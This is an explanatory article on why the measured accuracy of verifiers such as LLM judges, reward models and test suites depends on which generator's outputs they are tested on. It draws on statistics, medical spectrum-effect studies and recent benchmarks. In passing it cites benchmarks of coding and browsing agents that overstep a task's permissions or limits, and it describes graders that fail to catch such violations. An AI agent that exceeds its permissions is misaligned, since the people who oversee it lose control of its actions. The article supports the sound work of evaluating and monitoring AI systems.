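# Why a verifier's accuracy depends on the outputs it is measured on

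## What an accuracy figure for a verifier measures

In machine learning, a verifier is anything that accepts, rejects or scores a model's output. Some verifiers are people, such as a doctor who marks a chatbot's answer to a medical question, but most are software. A test suite runs code and checks its behaviour. A rule compares a final answer with an answer key. A model grader, often called an LLM judge, is a large language model instructed to mark another model's work. A reward model returns a numerical score, which developers mainly use to train other models. The model being checked is called the generator, or the policy while it is in training.

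A verifier's accuracy is usually given as a single number. *AMA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for the memory of AI agents over long tasks, reports that its model grader agreed with human verdicts on 92.67% of 300 answers. At least two people marked each answer as correct or incorrect, and a third judged it when those two disagreed. These human verdicts are the reference labels, the verdicts that count as true when someone scores the verifier. A held-out set is a fixed set of outputs with reference labels that played no part in building the verifier, and held-out accuracy is the share of the set on which the verifier's verdicts match the labels.

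All 300 answers came from GPT-5.2, with 50 from each subset of the benchmark. The sampling error is about three percentage points either way. That margin indicates the accuracy that another 300 GPT-5.2 answers, in the same proportions, would probably give. It does not cover answers from other systems, and the benchmark is meant to grade many systems.

### The figures in common use

The simplest figure is the agreement rate, the share of outputs on which the verifier's label matches the reference label. When people supply the reference labels, others might have chosen different ones, so careful reports also give the rate at which people agree with each other. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable chatbot behaviour, reports 86.7% agreement between its model grader and six annotators, and 88.9% among the annotators.

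Agreement between people also varies with the material. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) collects earlier results and lists 81% for people comparing replies on MT-Bench, a standard set of test questions, but 66% on Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on replies from anonymous models. The best-known figure for model graders, over 80% agreement with human preferences, comes from general chat tasks. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) repeats that result and adds that agreement varies with the task and the expertise of the human raters. A grader's measured agreement therefore depends partly on the choice of raters. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) avoid this difficulty by assuming that people either agree or settle their disagreements by a fixed protocol, and that the result is the truth. The definitions below make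 the same assumption.

Agreement combines two mistakes that have different consequences, rejecting a correct output and accepting a wrong one. The true-positive rate is the share of correct outputs that the verifier accepts; medicine calls it sensitivity and computer science often calls it recall. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that the verifier accepts, and specificity is one minus that rate. Precision is the share of accepted outputs that are correct, which is what matters to someone who sees only the accepted ones.

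Cohen's kappa corrects the agreement rate for luck. Two coins agree half the time, and two raters who both say "correct" nine times in ten will agree on most items even if neither looks at them. If $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ the agreement that the two raters' overall habits would produce by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}.$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The *EUDAIMONIA* grader scored 0.71, compared with 0.76 between people. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) counts a model grader as human-like if its average kappa lies within one standard deviation of a human baseline of 0.801.

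Reward models need a different accuracy figure because their scores have no natural cutoff between accept and reject. Evaluators give the model a prompt with a better and a worse response, and count it right if it scores the better one higher. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, define accuracy as the share of pairs ordered correctly, with half a point for a tie. Most published benchmarks instead drop ties from the count, according to *IsoVRBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that score generated video. One of the models it tests, VisionReward, gave no preference on 21% of pairs. It ranks seventh of nine if ties count as errors and second if they are dropped.

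The choice of pairs affects accuracy more than the tie rule does. *RightDiff* (2026) tests its reward models on two standard benchmarks and describes how their pairs were made. RewardBench draws on real conversations and on data from model training. RM-Bench takes a strong response, inserts an error into it, and pairs it with a weaker response that has more polished styling, so that a reward model that favours polish will fail. Both benchmarks use the same formula for pairwise accuracy, but they apply it to different kinds of pairs. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) also changed the format. Most of the test has one correct response among four, which lowers a random guesser's score from 50% to 25%. Leading models scored 20 or more points lower than on the original RewardBench. Part of such a drop comes from the format, because a model that wins 90% of its pairs, and whose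 errors are independent, beats three rivals at once only 73% of the time.

### Accuracy as a sum over outputs

Every one of these figures is an average, and writing the average out shows what it contains. Let $x$ be a prompt, $y$ an output, and $V(x,y)$ the verifier's verdict. Let $V^*(x,y)$ be the reference label. The output distribution $P$ gives the probability of each pair $(x,y)$, which depends on the prompts people send, on the generator, and on any step that selects among outputs before the verifier is scored. Then

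$$\mathrm{accuracy}_P(V) = \sum_{(x,y)} P(x,y)\cdot \mathbf{1}[V(x,y) = V^*(x,y)],$$

where the last factor is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model grader may return different verdicts on the same output from one run to the next, in which case the probability of a right verdict replaces the 1 or 0.

Accuracy can also be defined by the verifier's mistakes. The error set is the set of outputs on which $V$ and $V^*$ differ. The standard textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) defines a prediction rule's error as the probability of this set, so accuracy is one minus the probability that $P$ gives to it. The verifier and the reference standard alone determine which outputs are in the error set, and the output distribution alone determines their weights. These weights can affect accuracy unless the error set is empty, as it is for a sound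 and complete proof checker when the reference standard is formal validity.

Statisticians' notation for error includes a subscript for the distribution, which the phrase "94% accurate" leaves out. For example, *On Localized Discrepancy for Domain Adaptation* (2020) writes separate errors for the same rule on a source distribution $P$, which has labelled data, and a target distribution $Q$, which has none.

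A made-up example shows how much the subscript can matter. Suppose the verifier is a test suite for a programming exercise. No test covers empty input, and the time limit is so tight that a few correct but slow programs fail. The same tests check programs from two generators, whose output distributions are $P$ and $Q$.

| | Under $P$ | Under $Q$ |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and accepted | 60% | 40% |
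| Wrong and rejected | 34% | 10% |
| Wrong but accepted | 2% | 48% |
| Correct but rejected | 4% | 2% |
| Accuracy | 94% | 50% |
| True-positive rate | 94% | 95% |
| False-positive rate | 5.6% | 83% |
| Precision | 97% | 45% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.87 | 0.11 |

In both columns, the test suite misjudges the same set of programs. It passes programs that break only on empty input and fails correct programs that run slowly. These programs have a probability of 6% under $P$ and 50% under $Q$. The second generator mostly writes programs that pass the suite but crash on empty input. The suite's true-positive rate hardly changes, because the two generators' correct programs are much alike.

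The mix of outputs also affects accuracy on real benchmarks, though usually less. The best reward model in the *RewardBench 2* results scored 98.4% on the subset that tests for on-topic answers and 66.3% on the one that tests precise instruction following. Its headline score of 84.1% is an unweighted mean over six subsets of very different size. Weighting the scores by the number of prompts in each subset gives about 88.7%. Only the weighting differs between the two figures, and neither weighting matches the mix that a developer's own users would produce.

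### What the share of correct outputs does by itself

The gap between $P$ and $Q$ combines two changes. The share of correct outputs falls from 64% to 42%, and the wrong outputs become wrong in a different way. The share is the easier of these to isolate. Write $s$ for the share of outputs that are correct, and hold the true-positive rate (TPR) and false-positive rate (FPR) fixed. Then

$$\mathrm{accuracy} = s\cdot \mathrm{TPR} + (1-s)(1-\mathrm{FPR}), \qquad \mathrm{precision} = \frac{s\cdot \mathrm{TPR}}{s\cdot \mathrm{TPR} + (1-s)\,\mathrm{FPR}}.$$

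Take a verifier that accepts 95% of correct outputs and 20% of wrong ones.

| Share correct | Accuracy | Precision | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| 80% | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| 20% | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| 5% | 0.81 | 0.20 | 0.27 |

Between the rows for 80% and 20%, accuracy falls by nine points and precision falls from 0.95 to 0.54. The verifier's error rates are the same in both rows, but at 20% there are four wrong outputs for every correct one, and the verifier accepts a fifth of the wrong ones. A team that measured precision on a strong generator and then applied the verifier to hard problems, where most attempts fail, would find nearly half of the accepted outputs wrong.

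Accuracy moves less because it is a weighted mean of the true-positive rate and the specificity, so it always lies between them, here between 0.80 and 0.95. If the two are equal, the share of correct outputs has no effect on accuracy. Under $P$ the test suite had a true-positive rate of 93.8% and a specificity of 94.4%, so no change in the share of correct programs could have brought its accuracy below 93.8%. The fall to 50% under $Q$ comes entirely from the change in the kind of wrong program.

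Kappa peaks in the middle of the table and falls towards both ends. Near either end, almost all outputs belong to one class, so chance agreement approaches 1 and the verifier has little room to do better than chance. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) reports that human experts agreed with one another on 92.6% of annotations but had a kappa of only 0.067, because nearly all the items were correct. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their permissions, one model grader has a kappa of 0.85 against human labels for one type of violation and about zero for two others, which hardly ever occur. Someone who saw only the kappas would conclude that the grader is excellent at detecting the first type and useless for the other two.

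Statisticians have known for decades that prevalence affects kappa, and they disagree about the remedy. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two examiners graded the left eyes of 60 dogs as fit or unfit for breeding. They agreed on 53, for a kappa of 0.18. The paper then rebalances the table so that both classes are common, keeps the 53 agreements, and gets 0.77. But the rebalancing changes more than the prevalence. In the real data, the examiners agreed on only one unfit eye and disagreed on seven eyes, which is too little evidence to tell whether they could recognise unfit eyes reliably. In the rebalanced table, they agree on 26 unfit eyes. A low kappa on a lopsided set can therefore be a fair warning that the set holds almost no evidence about the rare class.

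Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, instead hold sensitivity and specificity fixed, as the table above does, and still find that kappa falls once one class exceeds about 60% of cases. They recommend a different chance-corrected coefficient. Where reference labels exist, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, favour the plain average of sensitivity and specificity, with no chance correction. That average is 0.875 in every row of the table.

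Their example shows why the choice of metric matters. Two model graders look for safety violations in 1,000 responses, of which 8.3% are violations. Grader A catches 76% of the violations and clears 85% of the harmless responses; grader B catches 57% and clears 92%. B has the higher accuracy, 0.90 to 0.85, but A has the higher balanced accuracy, 0.81 to 0.75. At these rates, A would also have the higher plain accuracy if violations made up more than about 27% of the set, so a team that picked B for its accuracy would have picked it partly because violations were rare in the test data. Pairwise accuracy avoids this problem because every pair contains exactly one better response, but it can still change with what the responses are like.

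Some reliability coefficients depend even more on the test set. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark short answers against ten-point checklists and computed KR-20, a coefficient from educational testing that measures how consistently a test's items rank the people who take it. KR-20 was 0.522 for the grader's verdicts and 0.523 for verdicts with no errors. In simulation, with the grader's error rate fixed at 4.72%, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers varied in quality. A low value may mean only that the answers were all about equally good.

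### Random and systematic errors

If a verifier's true-positive and false-positive rates were the same on every set of outputs, a reader could calculate every other figure for a new set from its share of correct outputs. Whether the rates are fixed depends on the kind of error the verifier makes. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, distinguish random errors from systematic ones. An error is random if its probability depends on nothing about the prompt or output except whether the output is correct, and systematic if it depends on anything else about them. In their experiments, the verifier with random errors flips a fixed fraction of verdicts. Among the verifiers with systematic errors, one rejects correct answers that use a particular formatting mark, another accepts wrong answers that are numerically close to the right one, and a third accepts anything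 that contains a certain keyword.

Random errors leave both rates the same on every output distribution, but systematic errors can change them, because the feature that triggers the errors may be rare in one generator's outputs and common in another's. The rates then depend on the case mix, meaning the proportions of different sorts of output among the correct outputs and among the wrong ones. The test suite in the example had a false-positive rate of 5.6% under $P$ because few of that generator's wrong programs failed only on empty input. A second verifier that accepted a random 5.6% of wrong programs and otherwise matched the suite's rates would produce the same table on $P$, so no summary computed from the table's four cells could distinguish the two. On $Q$, the random verifier would still score about 94%, while the suite would score 50%.

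Repeating the measurement does not separate random from systematic errors either. *The Coin Flip Judge?* found that a model grader, run again on the same item at an ordinary randomness setting, gave the same verdict 86% of the time. This inconsistency does not show that the grader's errors are random in the sense used here, because its verdicts could vary only on long answers, which would make its errors systematic. A test suite always gives the same verdict on the same output. The errors of such a verifier depend only on the output, so they can look random only while the features that trigger them are equally common across the generators being compared.

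Practical verifiers' errors seldom look random. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) lists sensitivity to prompt wording, candidate order and the grader's own knowledge, and warns of graders whose performance is uneven across an evaluation set. Zhu's grader accepted 10.4% of the points that answers had failed to make and rejected 0.1% of those they had made. Of its 85 mistakes, 25 fell on five of the 130 checklist lines. Its measured accuracy would have been noticeably lower on a set of questions that used those five lines more heavily, and higher on a set without them.

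Whether a verifier's true-positive rate (TPR) and false-positive rate (FPR) stay the same on a different set of outputs has to be tested, but much current practice assumes that they do. Lee and colleagues rely on this assumption to correct the scores that model graders give. If a generator's true share of correct outputs is $\theta$, the grader will accept a share $p = \theta\cdot\mathrm{TPR} + (1-\theta)\cdot\mathrm{FPR}$. With a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3, the accepted share overstates the accuracy of every generator that is right less than 75% of the time and understates the accuracy of better ones. Solving for $\theta$ removes the bias, and a small hand-labelled set supplies the two rates. In simulations where the generators' true share of correct outputs differed from that of the labelled set, this correction stayed unbiased while three rival methods became biased.

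The simulation, however, keeps each of the two rates the same on both sets, so it shows what follows if the rates match, not whether they do. With real graders, they can differ. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that the gap between one grader's true-positive and false-positive rates was 0.18 on one model's biology answers and 0.53 on another's. To apply a published figure to a new batch of outputs, a person has to work out which parts of the figure carry over and what would have to be true of the verifier's errors for them to do so.

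## How error rates change with the source of the outputs

The true-positive and false-positive rates each count one class of outputs, so adding more wrong outputs of the same kind as before moves neither. Many people conclude that the two rates are fixed properties of a verifier, which a team can measure once and reuse. That conclusion depends on the words "of the same kind". Let $a(x,y)$ be the probability that the verifier accepts output $y$ to prompt $x$. For outputs drawn from $P$,

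$$\mathrm{FPR}_P = \sum_{(x,y)\ \text{wrong}} P(x,y \mid \text{wrong})\cdot a(x,y),$$

and the true-positive rate is the same sum over the correct outputs. Each rate is an average over a case mix. A generator that makes different mistakes will change the average even if it makes them just as often.

### The spectrum effect in medicine

The same problem arose in medicine long before machine learning. A diagnostic test returns positive or negative for each patient, and a more thorough examination supplies the reference label. Sensitivity is the share of ill patients the test classifies correctly, specificity is the share of healthy patients it classifies correctly, and prevalence is the share of all patients who are ill. Doctors learn early that the meaning of a positive result depends on prevalence, and they often learn that sensitivity and specificity do not. The teaching article *Foundational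 Statistical Principles in Medical Research* (2021) describes the two as "inherently stable" and mentions the exceptions only in a parenthesis.

Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978), in *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests*, asked why so many tests were adopted enthusiastically in medical practice and then proved worthless. One of their examples was the carcinoembryonic antigen test, which measures a blood protein that some cancers raise. They found that some evaluations had recruited too narrow a range of ill and healthy people, which made both sensitivity and specificity look too high. Others had not kept the reading of the test separate from the diagnosis, so one could influence the other. Later writers named the recruitment fault "spectrum bias". Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and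 diagnosis*, prefer "spectrum effect" because a test performs differently in different groups of patients, even in a flawless study.

The effect arises because most diseases come in degrees. A test for diabetes estimates a person's blood sugar with some error and compares the estimate with a threshold, so most of the people it misclassifies have a true value close to that threshold. Sensitivity therefore depends on the share of people with the disease who are only just over the threshold. Usher-Smith and colleagues give the example of a pregnancy test, which would look more accurate at an antenatal clinic, where nearly everyone is either clearly pregnant or clearly not, than in the wider community, which includes women in the first weeks of pregnancy.

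They also simulated two populations in which 20% of people had the disease. In one, many people lay near the threshold, and the test had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95%. In the other, the ill and the healthy formed two well-separated groups, and the test had a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 99%. Prevalence was the same in both, so the whole difference came from the case mix.

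A difference in a test's measured accuracy can change how a doctor treats a patient who tests positive. Usher-Smith and colleagues describe a hypothetical test for bacterial infection that has 97% sensitivity and 97% specificity in a study comparing infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with controls from an orthopaedic clinic. In a study of the general population, its sensitivity is 72% and its specificity is 92%. If one in ten of a family doctor's patients with these symptoms has a bacterial infection, a positive result means a 78% chance of infection on the clinic figures and a 50% chance on the population figures.

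Real tests vary as much. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a reanalysis of 23 meta-analyses covering 416 studies. Between the lowest and highest prevalence within a single review, sensitivity or specificity changed by 0 to 40 percentage points, and about a third of the reviews showed a statistically significant association with prevalence. In studies of a CT scan for blood clots in the lung, sensitivity rose from 69% to 98% and specificity fell from 97% to 58% as prevalence rose from 25% to 82%. A later analysis of 6,909 studies also found that, overall, sensitivity rose and specificity fell as prevalence increased.

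A change in prevalence does not by itself shift these error rates, because each rate is calculated within a single class. But prevalence tends to change together with the case mix. A hospital that sees more cases of a disease also tends to see more advanced ones, and many of its patients without the disease are there because they have something that resembles it. The same can happen when the generator or the prompts change. Harder prompts, for example, lower the share of correct outputs and also change what the correct and wrong ones look like. Willis (2008), in *Spectrum bias*, points out that a doctor usually needs to know how a test performs in the patient's own subgroup, while studies tend to report weighted averages over broad populations.

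### Reliability in educational testing

Educational testing has a parallel rule. Specialists in the field hold that reliability belongs to the scores a test yields in a particular population, and that calling the test itself reliable is a mistake. The reason lies in the definition. In classical test theory, an observed score is a true score plus an error, and reliability is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from differences in true scores:

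$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_E^2}.$$

Suppose the errors in a test's scores have a standard deviation of 5 points. In a mixed school where true scores have a standard deviation of 10, reliability is 100/125, or 0.80. In a selective class where true scores have a standard deviation of 5, the same test has a reliability of 25/50, or 0.50. Zhu's KR-20 values varied for the same reason.

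In the school example, the errors are the same size for everyone and only the spread of ability changes. The diabetes example shows the spectrum effect, where errors fall mostly on certain people, so a new population can change how often the test is wrong. A model grader can have both problems, but only the uneven errors affect its true-positive and false-positive rates.

### Wrong answers from stronger generators

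Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, measured how much a verifier's error rates depend on which model wrote the answers. They used 15 language models, GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, each as both a generator and a verifier. The problems, drawn from 12 benchmarks, included 2,347 in mathematics, 1,196 knowledge questions and 901 in verbal reasoning. Answer keys, which the verifiers did not see, supplied the reference labels. A verifier received a problem and one answer, wrote out its reasoning, and ended with a verdict of correct or incorrect.

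The design rules out two simpler explanations. Each generator answered each problem 64 times, and the researchers gave the verifier eight of those answers, four correct and four wrong where possible, so the share of correct answers was not much higher for strong generators. The researchers compared wrong answers only on problems that every generator had answered wrong at least once, and correct answers only on problems that every generator had answered correctly at least once, so each comparison used the same problems for every generator.

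The verifiers caught a much smaller share of the wrong answers from stronger generators. On the mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those from Qwen3-32B, so its false-positive rate on the smaller model's answers would greatly underestimate its rate on the larger model's. The trend held in all three domains and for nearly all verifiers. True-positive rates changed much less. They were mostly above 0.7 already, and they approached 1 on the strongest generators' answers.

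Zhou and colleagues attribute the fall to the kinds of mistakes generators make. Weak generators make surface-level errors, such as contradicting themselves. A strong generator may overlook a case early on and then reason consistently to a wrong answer, so the solution looks sound. To test this beyond a few case studies, they had a separate language model mark whether each solution contained surface-level errors. The share of solutions with such errors fell as the generators improved. This fits their explanation, although the model may have missed more errors in better-written solutions.

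Problem difficulty separately affected the true-positive rate. The researchers ranked the problems by the average success rate of the 15 generators and divided them into quarters. Verifiers accepted more of the correct answers as the problems got easier, but their rejection of wrong answers showed no clear trend. Their written reasoning suggests that a verifier tends to solve the problem itself and compare results. On a hard problem its own solution is often wrong, so it rejects a correct answer. Such mistakes appeared in 39.1% of the wrongful rejections on hard problems. More capable verifiers did little better on these problems. In mathematics, the average of the true-positive rate and specificity levelled off at around 0.65 on hard problems, however good the verifier was at solving problems overall.

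Coding agents, which are language models that edit software through a series of steps, show a similar pattern. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) had three model graders assess the code changes that 35 publicly released configurations of one agent had submitted for 250 real software issues, and compared the verdicts with the results of each project's tests. The more issues a configuration resolved, the more of its failed changes the graders accepted, even after Li controlled for which issues it had failed on. A follow-up with eight configurations of a different agent, on the same issues, found an average rank correlation of 0.94 between capability and false acceptance. Some of this association could come from the tests, because a test that wrongly fails a sound change makes the grader's acceptance look like a mistake, and capable agents may write more sound changes that a narrow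 test rejects.

A verifier's error rate also depends on how the wrong outputs in the test set were made. *HALLMARK* (2026) is a benchmark for verifiers that check whether a paper's cited references are real. Some of its fake references are altered versions of real ones, and GPT-5.1 invented others. Two model verifiers caught between 87% and 94% of the altered references but only 72% to 73% of the invented ones. GPT-5.1 caught 66% of the references it had invented. The set has only 90 invented references, so the gap between 73% and 66% could be chance, but the gap between altered and invented references is too large for that. Planting errors in good outputs is an easy way to build a test set because whoever plants them already knows which outputs are wrong, but a verifier's false-positive rate may be much lower on planted errors than on the errors a generator makes unprompted.

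A verifier's accuracy also depends on which generators produced its training data. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained model graders on answers from generators that solved 17% to 26% of a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems, then tested them on answers from generators that solved 42% to 50%. Each test item paired a correct and a wrong answer from the same generator, so the share of correct answers stayed at one half. Accuracy fell by 0.9 to 6.2 points across all nine combinations of base model and training method. Retraining the graders on the stronger generators' answers raised accuracy on those answers by 0.3 to 7.6 points.

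Harder-to-spot errors probably do not explain all of this drop. The graders that Singh and colleagues trained on strong generators' answers did worse on answers from weak generators than on answers from strong ones in eight of the nine combinations. Graders seem to lose some accuracy on unfamiliar answers, whether those answers come from stronger or weaker generators than the ones they were trained on.

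### Long outputs and single outputs

Error rates also change with the length of the output, and generators differ in how long their outputs are. AgentRewardBench is a collection of trajectories (records of everything an agent did on a task) from web-browsing agents, with experts' verdicts on them. Its test split has 1,106 trajectories from four agents. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, quote an earlier analysis of this collection without rerunning it. That analysis gives the following true-positive rates for three model graders.

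| Grader | Shortest third of trajectories | Long or capped trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| AER | 0.840 | 0.182 |
| GPT-4o | 0.884 | 0.364 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.876 | 0.477 |

If an agent finished 80% of its successful tasks in short trajectories and the rest in long ones, the GPT-4o grader would accept 78% of its successes. If the proportions were reversed, the grader would accept 47%, even though its acceptance rate for each length would be the same. Ameur and colleagues point out that length itself may not be the cause, since longer trajectories may come from harder tasks. They have planned an experiment on how trajectories are displayed to the grader, but have not run it.

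Long trajectories can also raise the false-positive rate. In *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for models that judge computer-use agents, the false-positive rate on one outside test set rose from 0.20 to 0.37 past 16 steps, while accuracy fell from 0.76 to 0.57. The graders saw only the last five screenshots, which cannot confirm that an agent completed a long task. The effect of length therefore depends on whether a grader that lacks evidence rejects by default, which loses true positives, or accepts by default, which adds false positives. In *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), a benchmark for reward models that score whole trajectories, accuracy was fairly stable below 4,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and dropped sharply above 32,000, where several evaluators did worse than random guessing.

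Other features are harder to predict. Li also tested graders on two customer-service agents, and one grader reversed a nine-point gap between them because it penalized a procedural habit that did not affect the benchmark's own reward. An agent's habits are part of its output distribution, so a verifier that penalizes a habit will have different false-negative rates on agents that show it to different degrees.

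A new source can also improve a rate. *ScopeBench* (2026) tests whether agents stay within a task's limits, using a grader that flags violations. On an existing set of 100 trajectories labelled by five people, the grader cleared 65.4% of the harmless ones. Eight of its nine false alarms were on trajectories that one or two of the five people had also flagged. On a sample of failing trajectories from the benchmark's own agents, it cleared 90.5% of the harmless ones, after adjustment for how the sample was drawn. The new sample may have had fewer borderline cases, but the labels also changed from a majority vote of five people to an expert's verdict, so either or both could explain the higher rate.

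*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) gives each wrong output its own false-acceptance rate $\alpha$, the probability that the verifier accepts that output on any one run. The ordinary false-positive rate is the mean of $\alpha$ over the generator's wrong outputs, so two verifiers with the same false-positive rate can perform differently when they are run more than once. Suppose verifier A accepts each wrong output with probability 0.3, while verifier B always accepts 30% of them and always rejects the rest. Both have a false-positive rate of 0.30. If each verifier is run twice and only outputs that pass both times are kept, A lets through 9% of the wrong outputs on average, while B still lets through 30%.

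Han measures where a verifier lies between these extremes with the correlation between two verdicts on the same wrong output,

$$\rho_v = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\alpha)}{\bar{\alpha}(1-\bar{\alpha})},$$

where $\bar\alpha$ is the mean. It is 0 for verifier A and 1 for verifier B, and two verdicts on each output in a sample are enough to estimate it. The sample has to consist of the generator's own errors. Outputs with $\alpha$ near 1 are the mistakes that this generator tends to make and this verifier tends to miss, and a verifier can do very well on planted errors, or on another model's errors, while missing most of these. They also make up a growing share of the wrong outputs that remain whenever someone keeps only what the verifier accepts.

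### Correcting a score with borrowed error rates

Someone who knows that a verifier makes mistakes can try to subtract them. The usual method is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of a screening test. It is the correction that Lee and colleagues apply to model graders. With $\mathrm{TPR}_0$ and $\mathrm{FPR}_0$ measured on a hand-labelled calibration set, and $p_a$ the share of generator $a$'s outputs that the verifier accepts, the corrected success rate is

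$$\hat\theta_a = \frac{p_a - \mathrm{FPR}_0}{\mathrm{TPR}_0 - \mathrm{FPR}_0}.$$

This gives the right answer, apart from sampling error, when the verifier's rates on the new outputs match the calibrated ones. Ameur and colleagues derived what it gives when they do not match. Let $\theta_a$ be the generator's true success rate, and let $\mathrm{TPR}_a$ and $\mathrm{FPR}_a$ be the verifier's actual rates on its outputs. The verifier accepts a share $p_a = \theta_a\mathrm{TPR}_a + (1-\theta_a)\mathrm{FPR}_a$. Putting this into the correction and subtracting $\theta_a$ leaves a bias of

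$$B_a = \frac{\theta_a(\mathrm{TPR}_a - \mathrm{TPR}_0) + (1-\theta_a)(\mathrm{FPR}_a - \mathrm{FPR}_0)}{\mathrm{TPR}_0 - \mathrm{FPR}_0}.$$

The numerator is the share of outputs the verifier accepts minus the share expected from the calibrated rates. The denominator is below 1 for any imperfect verifier, so dividing by it makes the error larger.

Suppose a verifier is calibrated on a weak generator's answers, where it accepts 90% of the correct ones and rejects 68% of the wrong ones. It is then used on a stronger generator that is right half the time, where it accepts 95% of the correct answers but rejects only 17% of the wrong ones. Zhou and colleagues measured both rejection rates for Qwen2.5-72B, and the acceptance rates are invented. The verifier accepts $0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.83 = 0.89$ of the stronger generator's answers, which is 39 points above its true accuracy. Correcting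 this figure with the weak generator's rates gives $(0.89 - 0.32)/(0.90 - 0.32)$, or 98%, which is 48 points too high. A larger calibration set from the weak generator would not help, because the example has no sampling error.

The bias is zero when the numerator is zero, which happens when both rates match their calibrated values but can also happen by accident. If the generator is right half the time, a true-positive rate five points above the calibrated one cancels a false-positive rate five points below it. The same differences would not cancel for a generator that was right 80% of the time. An accurate corrected score for one generator is therefore weak evidence that the verifier's rates hold for other generators.

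The correction can also leave two generators in the wrong order. If $a$ is better than $b$, their corrected scores are reversed exactly when $B_b - B_a$ exceeds $\theta_a - \theta_b$. A generator that is right 90% of the time, and on whose answers the calibrated rates hold, has a corrected score of 90%, but it ranks below the generator in the example, which is right half the time. When both generators share one calibration, the correction cannot fix a wrong order, because it applies the same increasing linear function to both acceptance rates and so keeps the generator with the higher acceptance rate ahead.

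The same problem occurs with real agents. In the earlier analysis of AgentRewardBench, the evaluators calibrated graders on three of the agents and corrected the score of the fourth, and the corrected scores ranged from 9.7 points too high to 18.6 points too low. For 20 pairs of successive coding-agent configurations, Li calibrated each grader on the older configuration and used the resulting error rates to correct the newer one's score. The correction raised the average error in the difference between the two scores from 3.8 points to 19.5.

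Part of Li's increase is noise, because the correction also magnifies the sampling error in the measured rates. In 24.6% of Li's statistical resamples, a grader's true-positive rate on an older configuration was no higher than its false-positive rate, so the correction gave no usable result. The comparison was also hard for the method. A grader with stable error rates shrinks the difference between two agents towards zero, and the correction is good at removing that shrinkage. Successive releases usually differ little, so there was little shrinkage to remove, and any change in the error rates mattered more.

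Running the same grader several times and taking the majority verdict does not always reduce its errors. Ameur and colleagues show that majority voting makes the verdict the grader already favors on each output more likely. For example, a wrong output that the grader accepts 70% of the time passes a majority vote of three independent runs 78% of the time.

### Rates measured for each kind of output

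Ameur and colleagues also show why the averages differ. When the correct outputs are sorted into kinds, for instance by length, the gap $\mathrm{TPR}_a - \mathrm{TPR}_0$ equals a covariance over the correct outputs in the calibration set. The covariance is between how many times as common each kind is among the new generator's correct outputs and how often the verifier accepts that kind. If the GPT-4o grader accepted long and short correct trajectories equally often, its true-positive rate would be the same on an agent with longer trajectories. The rate would also stay the same on an agent whose correct trajectories had the same mix of lengths as the calibration agents', however badly the grader handled long ones. The same holds for the false-positive rate, with wrong outputs in place of correct ones.

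An evaluator can therefore measure the two rates separately for each kind $x$, correct the acceptance rate within each kind, and average the results over the new generator's outputs:

$$\theta_a = \mathbb{E}_a\!\left[\frac{\mu_a(X) - \mathrm{FPR}(X)}{\mathrm{TPR}(X) - \mathrm{FPR}(X)}\right],$$

where $\mu_a(x)$ is the share of generator $a$'s outputs of kind $x$ that the verifier accepts. Ameur and colleagues tested this in a partly simulated benchmark with four agents. Correction with a single pair of rates missed the true success rates by 0.168 on average and did not rank the four agents correctly in any of 250 runs. With the true rates for each kind of trajectory, the average miss was 0.018.

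*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* similarly divides a single generator's outputs by the grader's confidence and estimates a pair of error rates for each group. This cut the mean squared error by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative tested. Error rates apparently vary enough within one model's outputs for the division to help.

Applying the rates for each kind of output to a new generator assumes that the verifier is equally likely to accept outputs of the same kind and reference label, whichever generator wrote them. The overall rates can change even when this holds. In Li's example, a new agent version solves extra tasks whose solutions are hard to recognise. The grader's overall true-positive rate falls, though on any one task it is equally likely to accept a correct solution from either version.

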